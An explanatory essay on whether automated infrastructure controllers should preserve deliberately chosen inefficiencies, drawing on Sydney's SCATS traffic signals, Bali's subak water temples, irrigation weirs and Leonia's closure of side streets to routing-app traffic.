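# Should AI infrastructure controllers preserve inefficiencies that communities chose deliberately?

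## What a controller optimises and what counts as inefficient

An infrastructure controller is an automated or bureaucratic system that sets how shared equipment runs to serve a stated objective. It may time traffic signals to cut travel time, adjust thermostats to lower the peak load on a power grid, or open canal gates to deliver more water. The people who live with the equipment sometimes want a setting that scores worse on that objective, and they may have good reasons. A setting that scores worse may also be a mistake that nobody has fixed. A controller that measures only its own objective cannot distinguish a deliberate choice from a mistake, because both lower the score in the same way.

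Sydney has had a disagreement of this kind for years. A state agency, Transport for NSW, runs the city's traffic signals, and the City of Sydney council has no power over them. In January 2018 the agency reprogrammed the signals in the core of the business district, cutting the longest wait for a green from 110 seconds to 90. *Green Lights More Often*, by the campaign group Better Streets, reports that in the agency's own monitoring, pedestrian waits fell by at least 18 per cent at every measured site and buses ran at least as fast as before on most streets. The lord mayor, Clover Moore, formally asked for the same timing across the inner city, but the agency has not extended it. In The Canberra Times' *Two minutes too long before crossing push to shorten pedestrian wait*, Harold Scruby of the Pedestrian Council of Australia complained that motorists, by his figures 6 per cent of road users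 in the centre, were controlling the movement of the 92 per cent on foot.

A shorter signal cycle lets fewer vehicles through the junction each hour, because the lights change more often and no traffic moves for a few seconds at each change. Whether that is a waste depends on what the signals are for.

### The control loop

Sydney's traffic signals run on the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS), which engineers in New South Wales developed in the 1970s. It now controls signals at more than 60,000 intersections in 200 cities, according to SCATS's *Move Smarter*. Like most controllers, it has five parts: sensors, a model, an objective, constraints and an action. McCann's *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin* describes them from a city engineer's point of view.

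The sensors are mostly wire loops in the road, close to the stop line, which register vehicles and the gaps between them. From the gaps the software works out a "degree of saturation", a figure for how fully traffic uses its green light:

DS = (g − (T − n × t)) / g

Here g is the length of the green in seconds, T is the total time during which no vehicle is over the loop, n is the number of vehicles, and t is the average gap between vehicles at maximum flow, which the system derives from its own records. Suppose a green lasts 30 seconds, ten vehicles cross, t is one second, and the loop is empty for a total of 16 seconds. Ten of those seconds are the gaps that moving traffic needs. The other six are unused green, the only waste the model measures, so the degree of saturation is 24/30, or 80 per cent.

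The objective is to bring competing approaches to the same degree of saturation. The constraints include a minimum and maximum cycle length (the time the lights take to run once through every movement), usually 40 and 120 seconds, and safety timings such as the time a person needs to finish crossing. The action is to set a new cycle length, share of green for each movement, and offset between neighbouring junctions. The loop repeats when new measurements arrive.

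That formula has no term for pedestrians. They affect the signal through the push button and the safety timings, and the button is a poor measure of how many people are waiting. Levinson (2026) points out in *Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data* that it usually records only the first request, so one person and a crowd look the same. In *Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories*, Levinson (2026) had to infer the number of pedestrians from how soon the first press came, and estimated about 332,000 crossings at 174 sites in a single day.

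The system also reflects its engineers' decisions about which streets matter. Dublin's engineers let only traffic on main roads count towards a longer cycle, and they can enter a calibration factor that gives the traffic on one approach more or less weight than its measured value.

Recent projects mostly change the sensors or the model and leave the control loop as it was. At Manly, a Sydney ferry terminal, the crowd at the kerb can grow from a dozen people to a thousand within minutes. Thermal cameras there now feed pedestrian counts into SCATS, so the controller can respond with longer or more frequent walk signals. The NSW Government reports a 34 per cent drop in people stepping out on the flashing red (*Wait less, walk safer*).

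Google's Green Light, which Vancouver joined in July 2026, uses driving data from Google Maps. It recommends signal timings that would reduce stops, idling and emissions, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Google then checks whether stops fell and traffic flowed better. Neither the recommendations nor this check has a stated measure of time spent waiting at the kerb.

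In electricity the objective is often cost. Chiu and Martinez's *From Dynamic Prices to Dispatchable Flexibility* describes tests in 2025 at two car dealerships in southern California. Software read the next day's hourly prices, cooled the buildings for two hours before the expensive period, and let them warm up during it. Heating and cooling load in that period fell by 54 to 77 per cent, and the day's energy bill by 9 to 16 per cent. Comfort was a constraint. The customers set a band of about 2.5°F either side of a target temperature, and the software had to stay within it. The team found no complaints, though household thermostat programmes have been less well received. A constraint like this protects people only up to the limit they set, because the controller can still make them less comfortable within the band to lower the bill.

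None of this needs machine learning. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the term "standard model" for the arrangement in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He finds the same pattern in control theory, operations research and economics.

### Efficient by which measure

An apparent inefficiency is any departure from the setting that is best by the controller's objective. That objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that captures only part of what people care about. Levinson compares three possible objectives for a traffic signal. Minimising vehicle delay gives pedestrians no direct weight. Minimising the delay of all persons can still leave a few pedestrians waiting a long time for a stream of cars. The third objective gives extra weight to time spent waiting at the kerb. A timing that is best by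 one of these objectives will usually be inefficient by the other two.

Economists use "inefficient" in at least three senses, which a hypothetical crossing can illustrate. The table gives the crossing's total daily waiting time under three settings.

| Setting | Drivers (hours) | Walkers (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 40 |
| Trimmed | 55 | 38 |
| Early walk | 65 | 30 |

The trimmed setting removes a few seconds in which all the lights were red for no safety reason. The current setting is technically inefficient because the same road and lights could produce less waiting for both groups. If nobody waits longer after the trim, the change is also a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. A setting that allows no further Pareto improvement is Pareto efficient.

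The early-walk setting is harder to judge. Compared with the trimmed setting, drivers lose ten hours and walkers save eight, so a move in either direction hurts someone, and both settings may well be Pareto efficient. Economists often judge such cases by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed, under which a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If walkers would pay $20 to avoid an hour at the kerb and drivers $12 to avoid an hour in the car, the walkers gain $160, the drivers lose $120, and the early walk passes. If everyone values an hour at $15, the walkers gain $120, the drivers lose $150, and it fails. The test does not require anyone to pay the compensation, so a change that passes may still leave the losers worse off.

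A study of real traffic signals gives a similar result. Levinson (2026), in *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?*, estimated that the average delay across 168 Sydney intersections was 39.8 seconds per pedestrian crossing, if everyone waits for the signal, and 10.4 seconds per vehicle. Serving pedestrians earlier at 95 sites would save 440 pedestrian-hours and add 886 vehicle-hours. With an average of 1.2 people per vehicle, that adds about 1,063 person-hours in vehicles, a net loss if all hours count equally. The change is worthwhile if an hour on foot at the kerb counts for more than 2.42 hours in a car. That threshold can be calculated from traffic data, but the data cannot show whether people's valuation lies above or below it.

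A controller that counts only drivers' time would switch the invented crossing from the early walk setting back to the trimmed one and record a saving of ten hours. At $20 and $12 an hour, removing this inefficiency would leave the people who use the crossing $40 a day worse off.

### Waste, or another goal?

Economists debated a version of this problem long before it arose in software. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), Harvey Leibenstein argued that economists were focusing on the wrong kind of inefficiency. Studies of resources misallocated because of monopolies and tariffs kept finding tiny losses; one put the gain from abolishing monopoly in the United States at a thirteenth of one per cent of income. Advisers from the International Labour Organization, however, were frequently cutting factories' unit costs by more than a quarter, mostly by rearranging the work and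 without new capital. Leibenstein called the kind of efficiency the studies missed X-efficiency. His most telling case is a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other, until new managers at the weaker plant began making rapid improvements with the same workforce. He concluded that people and firms do not work as hard or search for information as well as they could, but conceded that nobody had shown his cases to be representative.

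George Stigler of the University of Chicago answered in 1976 that apparent waste is often the pursuit of another goal. A weaver who slows down makes less cloth but gets more rest, and an observer who counts only cloth will record a loss. Stigler attributed other apparent waste to ignorance and mistakes, according to the summary of his criticism in the abstract of *X-Inefficiency Xists* (Leibenstein, 1978). *What is X efficiency?* (Peped) also lists among Stigler's explanations the difficulty of writing contracts that make one person act in another's interest. The quarrel was heated because Leibenstein had attacked the assumption that firms minimise their costs, according to *Retrospectives* (Perelman, 2011).

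Stigler gives the more useful warning for anyone running a controller, which is to look for output that the measure leaves out before cutting a shortfall. Such output explains why a town might keep a slow main street and feel no poorer. Leibenstein's view explains the refineries better, because their output changed with the management and it is hard to name anything of value that the workers or the owners had been getting from the old way of running the plant.

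One of Leibenstein's observations fits both accounts. When advisers went back to some of the Indian and Pakistani projects after a year or more, they found that the firms had returned to their old methods. Leibenstein attributed this to a lack of motivation. A follower of Stigler could reply that the new methods required attention that the managers preferred to give to other things.

That reply also shows a problem with Stigler's position. If every shortfall is proof that it serves some goal, no observation could count as waste, and "nobody wastes anything" is true only by definition. Stigler's position also ignores the question of whose goal is being served. *Why do firms choose to be inefficient*, a later essay on Leibenstein's side, blames low productivity largely on choices by managers who face little competition. A quiet life is a real goal for a manager, but the owners and customers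 who pay for it did not choose it. Mistakes are also still mistakes under Stigler's label, and people who learn of them will generally want them gone. This suggests a workable test for waste, which is whether the people who bear the shortfall would remove it if they knew about it and could.

### What happens to the variables left out

Russell's better-known point is that a strong optimiser will tend to use up the goods its objective omits, not just leave them uncounted. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls. Russell wrote that such a system will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

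*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, and a machine that maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and putting the freed resources into an attribute the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

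In their illustration, a person values the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If we also assume that no attribute can fall below zero, the person does best when each is 5, for a total of 20. A machine that maximises the sum of only the first two will raise them to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

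An extreme value is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their first result "may not even be suboptimal", because the gains can outweigh the losses. The harm can grow without limit only if two further conditions hold: the omitted attribute can fall very far, and no amount of the counted goods can make up for the loss. Goods also do not always compete; in the 2018 trial in Sydney, buses on most streets did no worse when pedestrians waited less. An objective that requires only a plausible value, such as a reservoir near its usual level, may also put less pressure on everything else. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises this possibility, though, as its title implies, holding something very steady can be a demanding objective too.

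SCATS shows a mild form of this effect. In one group of Dublin junctions that McCann describes, a main road at 88 per cent saturation requires a cycle of 100 seconds, and at 96 per cent it requires the maximum of 120. Heavy traffic therefore pushes the cycle to its limit, so the limit an engineer sets determines the longest wait for a pedestrian. The Sydney agency lowered its limit from 110 seconds to 90 without changing the system's objective.

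### Four kinds of apparent inefficiency

In each of four hypothetical towns, one pedestrian crossing stops traffic for about ten seconds longer than the controller's best setting would. The controller logs the same daily loss in all four.

In the first town, a loose cable makes the detector miscount, so the extra time is six seconds one day and fourteen the next. This is noise, meaning variation that nobody chose and that serves no purpose.

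The second town added the ten seconds for a primary school that closed eight years ago, and nobody has looked at the setting since. This is lasting waste, a persistent shortfall that those affected, here both drivers and walkers, would remove if they knew of it and could.

In the third town, the pause creates gaps in the traffic that let drivers turn safely out of a side road two streets further on. No one planned that, and the controller's model covers only the crossing. The pause has a hidden function, meaning a useful effect that the model leaves out, whether or not anyone intended it. The best-known real case is the rice terraces of Bali, where farmers coordinate their irrigation through water temples.

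In the fourth town, residents of a care home had said that they could not get across in time. At a town meeting, the engineer explained that the change would add about a minute to the drive through town at rush hour, and people voted for it anyway. This is a chosen difference, a departure that a community adopted knowingly, for its own reasons, and whose drawbacks it accepted. Another example is streets that residents deliberately made slow and that navigation apps then send drivers through.

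## Wasteful-looking practices that do hidden work

Defending an inefficiency because it has a hidden function takes different evidence from defending it because a community chose it. Suppose residents voted for a longer pause at a crossing. Anyone who defends the pause because of the vote has to show that residents knew its drawbacks and accepted them. Anyone who defends it because it lets drivers out of a side road only has to show that it does, which can be checked with a traffic count regardless of what anyone intended.

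A hidden function may even serve the controller's own objective. If the pause saves more time on the side road than it adds at the crossing, a controller that removes it to cut travel time will increase travel time. The planners who reorganised rice farming on the Indonesian island of Bali in the 1970s seem to have made a similar mistake. They wanted more rice, but they stopped a custom that had been protecting the harvest. Scholars still argue about how much of the damage came from stopping it.

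### Water temples and planting orders

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces that take water from rivers and springs through weirs, tunnels and canals. Farmers who share a source belong to a subak, an irrigation association of 50 to 400 members (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017, *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*). Each subak elects its leaders and fines members who steal water or skip maintenance. It meets every month at a temple near its water source, where farmers compare harvests and pests and agree when to plant. Larger temples bring together a dozen or more subaks along a stretch of river, and the most senior temple stands beside a volcanic lake that supplies water to much of the island.

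Neighbours planted on agreed dates, so their fields also lay empty at agreed times. Most regions grew two crops of native rice a year. The empty weeks looked like lost production to officials trying to raise output.

In the early 1970s Indonesia was struggling to feed its growing population and adopted the Green Revolution's fast-growing, high-yielding rice, which needs fertiliser and pesticide. *Blind Beliefs in Bali* (Lansing and Puranam, 2021), a business-school teaching case, traces the plan for Bali to consultants working for the Asian Development Bank, who recommended the new rice and more frequent planting. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 Boston Globe article, attributes the planting orders to the provincial government and describes the bank's part as an engineering project whose irrigation schedule matched the new rice. Both accounts agree that officials told farmers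 to drop the temple schedules and plant as often as they could. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 per cent of the terraces in southern Bali.

Harvests rose at first, but within about two years local agricultural and irrigation workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Planners put this down to coincidence and recommended more pesticide. Ludwig and Poliseli (2018), in *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, report that the brown planthopper, an insect, then ravaged the first new variety, IR-8. Farmers switched to IR-36, which resisted the planthopper but succumbed to the tungro virus, and then to PB-50, which succumbed to a fungus. Lansing and Puranam write that harvests began to recover when farmers went back to synchronised planting of their own accord.

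In its final evaluation, as quoted by Lansing and Puranam, the bank called the "high technology and bureaucratic solution" the major factor behind falls in yield and cropped area between 1982 and 1985. It also said that the cost of "the lack of appreciation of the merits of the traditional regime" was high. Stephen Lansing, the anthropologist who studied the temples, is not a neutral source for this verdict. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, he had tried to persuade development officials that the temples managed the ecology successfully, and they had gone ahead anyway. Still, the bank had little reason to blame its own side without cause. Irrigation projects also often failed at the time. ADB (2012) reports that only about 40 per cent of those it approved in the 1970s succeeded, against 61.5 per cent of those approved in the 1990s.

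### Why an empty field can protect a harvest

Insects and rats feed on growing rice, and some insects carry viruses from plant to plant. When a farmer cuts a field, the pests move to the nearest green one, and they can always find one nearby if neighbours plant on different dates. But if every field over a wide enough area lies fallow for some weeks, the pests have nothing to eat and their numbers fall.

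Fields that lie fallow together also start the next crop together, so they all need water at the same time. If the river doesn't carry enough, the farmers furthest downstream run short. Staggered planting spreads out the demand for water but keeps the pests fed.

Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, explain the resulting bargain with a game between an upstream farmer and a downstream farmer. A full harvest is worth 1. If both plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water he needs and gets a full harvest, while the downstream farmer loses δ to drought. If they plant on different dates, both have enough water but each loses ρ to pests. The joint harvest is 2 − δ with a shared date and 2 − 2ρ with separate dates, so a shared date produces more rice whenever ρ is greater than half of δ. But the downstream farmer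 gains from a shared date only if ρ is greater than δ.

Suppose drought would reduce a full harvest of 1 by 0.4, and pests would reduce it by 0.3. If both farmers plant on the same date, the upstream farmer harvests 1 and the downstream farmer 0.6, a total of 1.6. If they plant on different dates, each harvests 0.7, a total of 1.4. The downstream farmer does better by planting separately, but the upstream farmer would then lose 0.3, so he has a reason to give up some water. If he passes on enough to move 0.2 of the harvest downstream, each harvests 0.8, and neither would gain by switching dates.

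Surveys fit this reasoning. When Lansing's team asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse, those upstream worried more about pests and the others more about water. In another survey, 39 of 40 farmers said their harvests were about the same as their neighbours'. Data on water alone would show that upstream farmers take less than they could, but not why.

### Two models of the terraces

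A whole river valley cannot share one planting date as two farms can, because that would exhaust the water. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer simulated 172 subaks along two rivers, calculating harvests from rainfall, runoff, the growth of different rice varieties and the spread of pests. They compared seven coordination schemes, from one cropping pattern for all the subaks to a separate pattern for each. The single pattern caused the worst water shortage. When every subak had its own pattern, pests eventually destroyed up to the entire crop. The temples' own arrangement, with 14 groups of subaks that each kept their own schedule, produced the best results.

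According to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, the temple scheme performed better with both native and Green Revolution rice. If that is right, Bali could have adopted the Green Revolution rice without giving up the old calendar.

Janssen (2007) re-examined the original model in *Coordination in Irrigation Systems* and found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves depended on its assumptions about how pests behaved and how farmers made decisions. Lansing has made a stronger claim, telling the Santa Fe Institute that in repeated runs it was "almost impossible not to grow" a temple network. Janssen's result weakens that claim about how the network arose, but it has less bearing on the finding that an intermediate scale of coordination beats both extremes.

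The 2017 paper by Lansing and colleagues asks how such a pattern could arise without a planner. It places 10,000 farms on a square grid and gives each one of four planting schedules at random. A farm's harvest is

H = 5 − a / (0.1 + p) − b × w

where p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, w is the share of all farms on that schedule, and a and b set the severity of pests and water stress. In one run a was 0.5 and b was 9.6. At the random start, about a quarter of the farms match both nearby and overall, so a typical harvest is about 1.2. If all the nearby farms match while the four schedules remain equally common across the grid, it rises to about 2.1. If the whole grid adopts one schedule, the water term alone is 9.6 and the crop fails. The best arrangement combines agreement among neighbours with variety across the region.

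The simulated farmers come close to this by each copying, after every harvest, whichever of their four nearest neighbours did best. Within ten harvests, or five years at two crops a year, the farms have merged into irregular patches and yields have almost stopped rising. Copying a random neighbour gives poorer harvests. Patch sizes follow a power law, with many small patches and a few very large ones, and satellite images of six rice-growing regions in Bali show a similar distribution.

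That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears only in a narrow range, where b is about 20 times a, and the team tuned the model to Bali. *Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Gandica, Lansing and colleagues, 2021) also reports a similar distribution from a model from the physics of magnets, in which nobody copies those with better harvests. The patches fit a balance between local pests and shared water, but they cannot show how farmers reached that balance.

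### What the critics dispute

The anthropologist Andrew Vayda accused Lansing of confirmation bias, meaning that he had excluded other explanations from the start. The criticism has merit because officials in Bali introduced new rice varieties, promoted pesticides that also killed the insects that eat pests, and ended the shared fallow, all at once. The variety IR-8 was vulnerable to the brown planthopper in any case. Comparing harvests before and after cannot show how much harm each change caused.

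Lansing answered his critics in a 2012 article with Thérèse de Vet. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, objects that the article misquotes Vayda. Vayda had said that two insects, the brown planthopper and the green leafhopper, were a much smaller threat before the Green Revolution, but Lansing and de Vet responded with colonial reports of rats and mice. Lansing had better evidence from the 1990s, when field surveys in Bali found fewer pests of every kind in subaks that fallowed together. Research in Java suggests, however, that synchronised planting controlled pests well over areas of 10 to 100 hectares but poorly over thousands of hectares after a long fallow, apparently because the pests' natural enemies recovered too late.

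Scholars also dispute who controlled the irrigation. Lansing described the subaks as democratic bodies that ran it through the temples without rulers being involved. Henk Schulte Nordholt, a historian, and Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin, an anthropologist, argue that local lords helped manage irrigation and that rival dynasties competed for influence in the main temples. Hauser-Schäublin also doubts that the subak kept the same form for 900 years. Roth (2011), in *The Subak in Diaspora*, agrees that portraying the subaks as autonomous distorts Balinese history.

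Whether a shared fallow starves insects does not depend on the lords' role in setting the schedule. But a schedule that a lord imposed would not be the community's choice, even if it protected the harvest.

Much of the case still holds. A shared fallow can suppress pests at the right scale, planting at the same time strains the water supply, and the bank itself blamed the new regime for falling harvests. It is still unclear how much of the damage came from the loss of coordination and how much from the seed and the pesticide. The evidence also does not show that the temples had found the best possible schedule or that anyone founded them to control pests, though the shared fallow could serve that function without anyone having intended it.

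### Weirs and gates

Farmers who share canals, as in Bali, also need a way to divide the water. One method is proportional distribution, which FAO, the United Nations food agency, defines as giving each smaller canal a flow in proportion to the area it irrigates. *Designing Irrigation Structures for Mountainous Environments*, a handbook from the International Water Management Institute (IWMI), describes a simple device for this in West Sumatra. Farmers lay a hardwood log across a canal and cut a notch in it for each branch. The log has no moving parts, and when the flow falls, every branch gets proportionally less. When the wood wears down, the farmers install an exact copy in front of clan elders and everyone whose water passes over it.

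An adjustable gate lets an operator decide how much water each branch gets. Suppose farms A, B and C, in that order down the canal, cover 5, 3 and 2 hectares and normally receive 5, 3 and 2 litres a second. In a dry week the canal carries only 6 litres a second. Farm A's rice is in flower and needs 4.5 litres a second, B's is nearly ripe and needs 0.5, and C's is young and needs 1. Each litre a second that a farm is short of what it needs reduces its harvest by half a tonne.

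| Dry-week rule | A (l/s) | B (l/s) | C (l/s) | Rice lost (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional weir | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Gates left at normal volumes | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gates reset to crop need | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The weir loses the most rice in this week, but it cuts everyone's water by the same 40 per cent, whatever they are growing, and anyone on the bank can check the cut. Gates at their normal settings protect whoever is upstream. Suanda, Suryadi and Kasniari recommend improving the subak by setting the gates according to crop need. This puts the total harvest first, but it requires an operator who knows the state of every crop and whom the farmers trust. B, whose share falls from 1.8 to 0.5, has to take the operator's word that the rice can do without the water.

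A weir also lets farmers bargain. B could lend A water, and the farmers in West Sumatra sometimes block notches with mud to take turns while they prepare their land. Software could set gates to the same proportions, but whoever runs it could later change them without the farmers noticing.

Roth reports that the irrigation engineer Lucas Horst traced disputes between subaks and government agencies in Bali to projects that altered the subaks' devices for dividing water. According to a paper from ODI, a London think tank, Horst preferred a design that gave each group of farmers a reservoir and combined it with proportional dividers or with structures that were either open or shut.

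Roth saw a similar dispute in Kertoraharjo, a village on Sulawesi where the state settled 350 Balinese families in the early 1970s. A government irrigation system reached them about ten years later, with gated boxes for sending water to each canal in turn. Officials regarded local water management as separate from religion and barred the subaks from it. Many farmers found the boxes crude and hard to check, and complained that canals overflowed when the gates were shut. They removed the gates from many boxes and in some places built Balinese proportional dividers instead.

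They knew what they were rejecting and had their reasons, so the dividers are at least partly a deliberate choice. By contrast, the settlers founded the village's first subaks before any canal water arrived, to hold farming rituals and to have a recognisably Balinese organisation, so those subaks were not a hidden irrigation system.

Repair work can also have a hidden function. Traditional weirs in Bali needed frequent communal repairs, and the government replaced some of them with concrete ones. The International Water Management Institute found that the concrete weirs saved farmers labour, but the extra production did not cover their cost, and the government became responsible for maintaining them. Farmers had renewed their claims to water by repairing the weirs together, and without that work the subak, their irrigation association, grew weaker.

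### Where modernisation helped

About half of Indonesia's 7.4 million irrigated hectares need rehabilitation. Much of this disrepair is lasting waste, since few farmers would choose a silted canal. From 2018 to 2024, a national project lined canals and upgraded the structures that control and measure the flow. *Irrigation Rehabilitation and Farm Economic Outcomes*, a June 2026 study of 1,586 households by Ahmed, Ginting and colleagues, compared farmers on repaired canals with similar farmers elsewhere.

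In West Java, dry-season income per hectare after variable costs was 73 per cent higher along the repaired canals. Rice yields that season were 11.5 per cent higher, and farmers cultivated about a third more land. In drier Nusa Tenggara, the gain was about 10 per cent, and only in the rainy season. The project did not choose its sites at random, so the team treats these figures as strong associations rather than proof of cause. They are still large enough to count against a general suspicion of modernisation.

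The project also worked through farmers' organisations. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's *Indonesia Strategic Irrigation Modernization and Urgent Rehabilitation Project Completion Note* records 1,207 water users' associations with members trained in decision-making, against a target of 390.

In West Java, more reliable water discouraged saving it. Only 6 per cent of households on repaired canals used water-saving practices, compared with 28 per cent of other households. The extra dry-season rice is also a reason to keep watching for pests, because the survey covers only one point in time and Bali's harvests also rose at first, before pests damaged them.

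### Legibility and Chesterton's fence

The political scientist James Scott gave a general account of failures like Bali's in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. He argued that officials try to make society "legible", meaning simple and uniform enough to understand and manage from a central office. In one of his examples, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones grew poorly because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had damaged the soil. An order to plant rice as often as possible is also legible, since an official can check it by counting crops. The temple calendar was much less legible, especially to officials who had classified it as religious.

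People take Scott's argument too far when they use it to defend whatever an outsider finds hard to understand. Scott accepted that governments need legible populations to provide public health and relief. In Bali, the bank began to listen only when Lansing and Kremer turned the temple calendar into a computer model, which made the custom legible and helped to save it. Local arrangements can also be unfair in ways that outsiders have trouble seeing. In one part of the Sulawesi system, Balinese farmers took over the official water users' association and excluded their Toraja neighbours.

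Chesterton's fence is a rule of thumb from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. He argued in 1929 that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road must find out why it is there before removing it. The rule would have slowed Bali's planners down, but it might not have stopped them. Lansing and Puranam doubt that any one farmer or priest could have explained the whole system, and expect that they would have given a religious explanation. A planner who heard that the schedule honoured a goddess could have concluded that this was its purpose and that it had nothing to do with yields. He would have done better to ask what happens when the practice stops, which he could have tested in one valley first.

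Applied strictly, the rule also protects too much. Nobody needs to learn the history of a silted canal before clearing it, and some practices persist for no discoverable reason. Even people who value a custom sometimes make exceptions to it. In Alam Buana, a Balinese village near Kertoraharjo, the subak sets a period for transplanting rice but lets farmers whose fields flood replant whenever they can.

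## When a community has deliberately chosen something

Establishing that a community chose a practice requires finding out who decided, what they knew and what they gave up. Stopping the practice for a season can show its effects, but not whether anyone chose it. Streets provide good examples because towns hold votes and pass ordinances about them, and because navigation apps have forced many towns to make decisions about traffic they had never had to think about.

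### Conditions for a deliberate choice

A community has deliberately chosen something when a body entitled to speak for it knew of the alternative, expressed the choice in a rule or an act, and accepted a drawback. The power to reverse the choice is useful evidence that it was deliberate, but isn't required.

A choice belongs to a community only if it was made by a body entitled to speak for it. If a man drags his bins into the road to slow the traffic, his street hasn't chosen to slow it. The body doesn't need legal power over the road to speak for residents. An elected council can say what its town wants on a state-owned highway, and that is enough to make the choice the town's own. Whether other people must obey it depends on who has legal power over the highway.

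A community can deliberately turn down a faster setting only if it knows the setting exists, but it does not need exact figures. It was enough for the residents who voted for a longer pause outside a care home to know that the pause would add about a minute to the drive through town.

A deliberate choice also requires an act, because a wish that nobody acts on is hard to tell from a complaint. A written rule is the best evidence because it has a date, a scope and usually a vote, but it isn't essential. Balinese settlers on Sulawesi made their choice plain without writing anything down when they removed the gates from the government's irrigation boxes. Keeping something unchanged can also count, but only if somebody proposed a change and the community rejected it.

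The community has to bear at least part of the burden of an inefficiency it chooses. A town that puts the whole burden on outsiders has shown only that it wants quiet streets when it gives up nothing for them. The more its own people give up, the stronger the evidence that they care about what they chose.

A choice can be deliberate even if the community cannot reverse it, as when a town sells land for a bypass. The power to reverse a choice matters later, when someone asks whether it still stands. If a council could repeal a rule at its next meeting but keeps it after a debate, people probably still want it. If nobody has looked at the rule for years, its survival is little evidence that they do. For example, one town deliberately added a pause for a school, but the pause became waste after the school closed, and the town kept it for eight more years.

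### How a router finds a quiet street

A navigation app represents the road network as a set of links, each with a travel time, and searches for the route with the shortest total time. Suppose 1,000 cars cross a town each morning. If x cars take the main road, the trip takes each of them 10 + x/100 minutes. A side street takes 15 minutes no matter how many cars use it.

At first only locals know about the side street. All 1,000 cars take the main road, and each needs 20 minutes, for a total of 20,000 minutes. An app that includes both routes can save the first driver five minutes. Each car that leaves the main road makes it slightly faster for the rest, and drivers keep switching until both routes take 15 minutes, with 500 cars on each. The total falls to 15,000 minutes, and no driver is worse off.

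A controller that minimised total driving time would send even more cars past the houses on the side street. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, explains that drivers who each pick their fastest route do not minimise congestion, because each ignores the delay they cause others. With 500 cars on the main road, one more car delays each of the others by a hundredth of a minute, or five minutes in all. Total time is lowest, at 14,375 minutes, when only 250 cars stay on the main road and 750 take the side street.

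The sum leaves out the people in those houses. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists what such traffic can bring them: noise, pollution, danger outside schools, and repair bills for roads not built to carry it. In the example, diverting 500 cars saves 5,000 minutes, or ten minutes per diverted car. If the side street has 100 households, and each would give up six seconds to avoid one passing car, that adds up to ten minutes per car, which cancels the saving.

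Real side streets also slow down as they fill, so the example makes the app look better than it is. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (2017) simulated what happens as more drivers use routing apps. Cars left the freeway for roads with traffic lights and stop signs, which handle heavy traffic less efficiently, and the outcome could be poor for drivers as a group as well as for residents.

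### Leonia closes its side streets

Leonia, New Jersey, a borough of fewer than 9,000 people, lies about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had used the borough as a shortcut for decades. By 2018, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), apps such as Waze were sending thousands of cars a day through Leonia, which had 18 police officers. Jeffrey reports in *Waze rerouting prompts New Jersey suburb to impose fines on non-residents* that many residents could not get out of their driveways. The borough also worried about how fast ambulances and fire engines could get through.

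On 22 January 2018, Leonia began closing about 60 side streets to drivers who neither lived nor had business in the borough. The closures covered the morning and evening rush, a total of nine hours a day, and violators faced a $200 fine. Three main roads stayed open to everyone.

The rule targeted the apps more than individual drivers. Courthouse News quotes the police chief, Tom Rowe, as wanting to "put these streets out of play". The mayor, Judah Zeigler, made the same point in CBS News' *Leonia's Traffic Ban Faces Backlash From Businesses*, adding that the rule would still work if a few drivers broke it. The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. Even so, Zeigler reported that far fewer cars were backing up on the town's streets. If he was right, the signs and the changed maps were enough to reduce the backups without enforcement.

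The signs also kept away people the town wanted. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reports that one café owner said sales were down by at least 30 per cent, and that shopkeepers protested outside the borough hall. The signs said that residents were exempt but did not mention customers. Zeigler agreed to replace the signs but refused to repeal the ban.

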